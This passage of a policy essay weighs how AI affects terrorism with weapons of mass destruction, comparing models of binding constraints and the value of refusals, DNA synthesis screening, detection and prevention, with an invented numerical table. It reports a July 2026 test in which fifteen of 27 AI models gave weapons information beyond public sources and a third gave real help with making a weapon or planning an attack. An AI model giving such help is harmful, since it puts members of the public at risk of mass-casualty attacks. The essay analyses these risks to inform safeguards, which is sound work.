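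If a machine does the work, the user's manual skill and the record of what trained and untrained attackers achieved hardly matter. Access to the machine could become a bottleneck instead. Kempkey and colleagues think agents are least capable at the last stage, carrying out an attack in the physical world, and can't yet get past purchase controls or physical security on their own. Agents could therefore remove the knowledge constraint almost completely and still leave the other constraints in place.

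### What each view implies for safeguards

Suppose AI has already raised the share of plotters with enough knowledge to 80 per cent. This table compares four safeguards that each halve one factor in the invented example.

| What the safeguard halves | Deaths if the factors multiply | Deaths if the scarcest factor sets the result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 160 | 400 |
| Share who know enough (refusals and access controls) | 80 | 400 |
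| Share who can obtain materials (screening) | 80 | 250 |
| Share who escape detection (policing and monitoring) | 80 | 200 |
| Number of plots (prevention) | 80 | 200 |

If the factors multiply, all four safeguards work equally well and a government should start with the cheapest. In the other model, halving the share who know enough saves nobody, because 40 per cent still know enough and only 40 per cent can escape detection. Stricter controls that cut the share who know enough to 20 per cent would halve the deaths. So the value of refusals may depend on how many people get around them.

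At present many people could get dangerous knowledge from an AI model. Bergen cites a test, published in July 2026, in which the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen gave information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave "real assistance" with making a weapon or planning an attack. A plotter needs only one such model, so a refusal by the most careful company may achieve little unless others follow. Someone who believes knowledge is the binding constraint should worry most about the decision to release a model for download, because nobody can reverse it. The problem extends beyond chatbots. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that 61.5 per cent of the biological AI tools one analysis classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

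Screening materials works no matter where the buyer's knowledge came from. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* treats the manufacture of DNA as a critical control point because that is where a digital design becomes a physical molecule. It warns that AI-designed sequences strain existing screening. When Righetti wrote in 2025, government guidelines for suppliers were voluntary and practice varied.

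Screening may become more valuable as AI improves. Righetti assumes that novices find practical obstacles harder to overcome than PhDs do, partly because they have less plausible reasons for their orders. In Righetti's estimates, AI raises the share of expected attacks by people without such doctorates from about a quarter to nearly four-fifths. Screening that mainly stops novices would then stop a larger share of attacks, unless AI also helps novices get past it. Righetti's central estimates leave novices' success rate at this step unchanged, even though the scenario includes help with planning. Screening also wouldn't stop insiders who already have access to materials.

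Detection doesn't depend on assumptions about what plotters know, and it has stopped most of the recorded plots. People who think motive and policing matter most would give priority to protecting what already works, such as tips from friends and relatives. AI could make detection harder if plotters ask it for help they would once have sought from other people. Companies could replace some of the lost warnings by monitoring conversations with their AI systems, but they can't monitor conversations with downloaded models.

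Preventing radicalisation, if it works, lowers A and so reduces deaths in both models. Glazzard and colleagues describe radicalisation as a social process that varies greatly from person to person. They argue that chatbots will therefore struggle to radicalise people on a large scale, but the same variation makes prevention hard to standardise. Prevention is also almost impossible to evaluate for the rarest weapons. If fewer than one capable person in a million would try in a given year, as Righetti estimates, attacks would be too rare for anyone to tell from their number whether a programme had reduced the rate.
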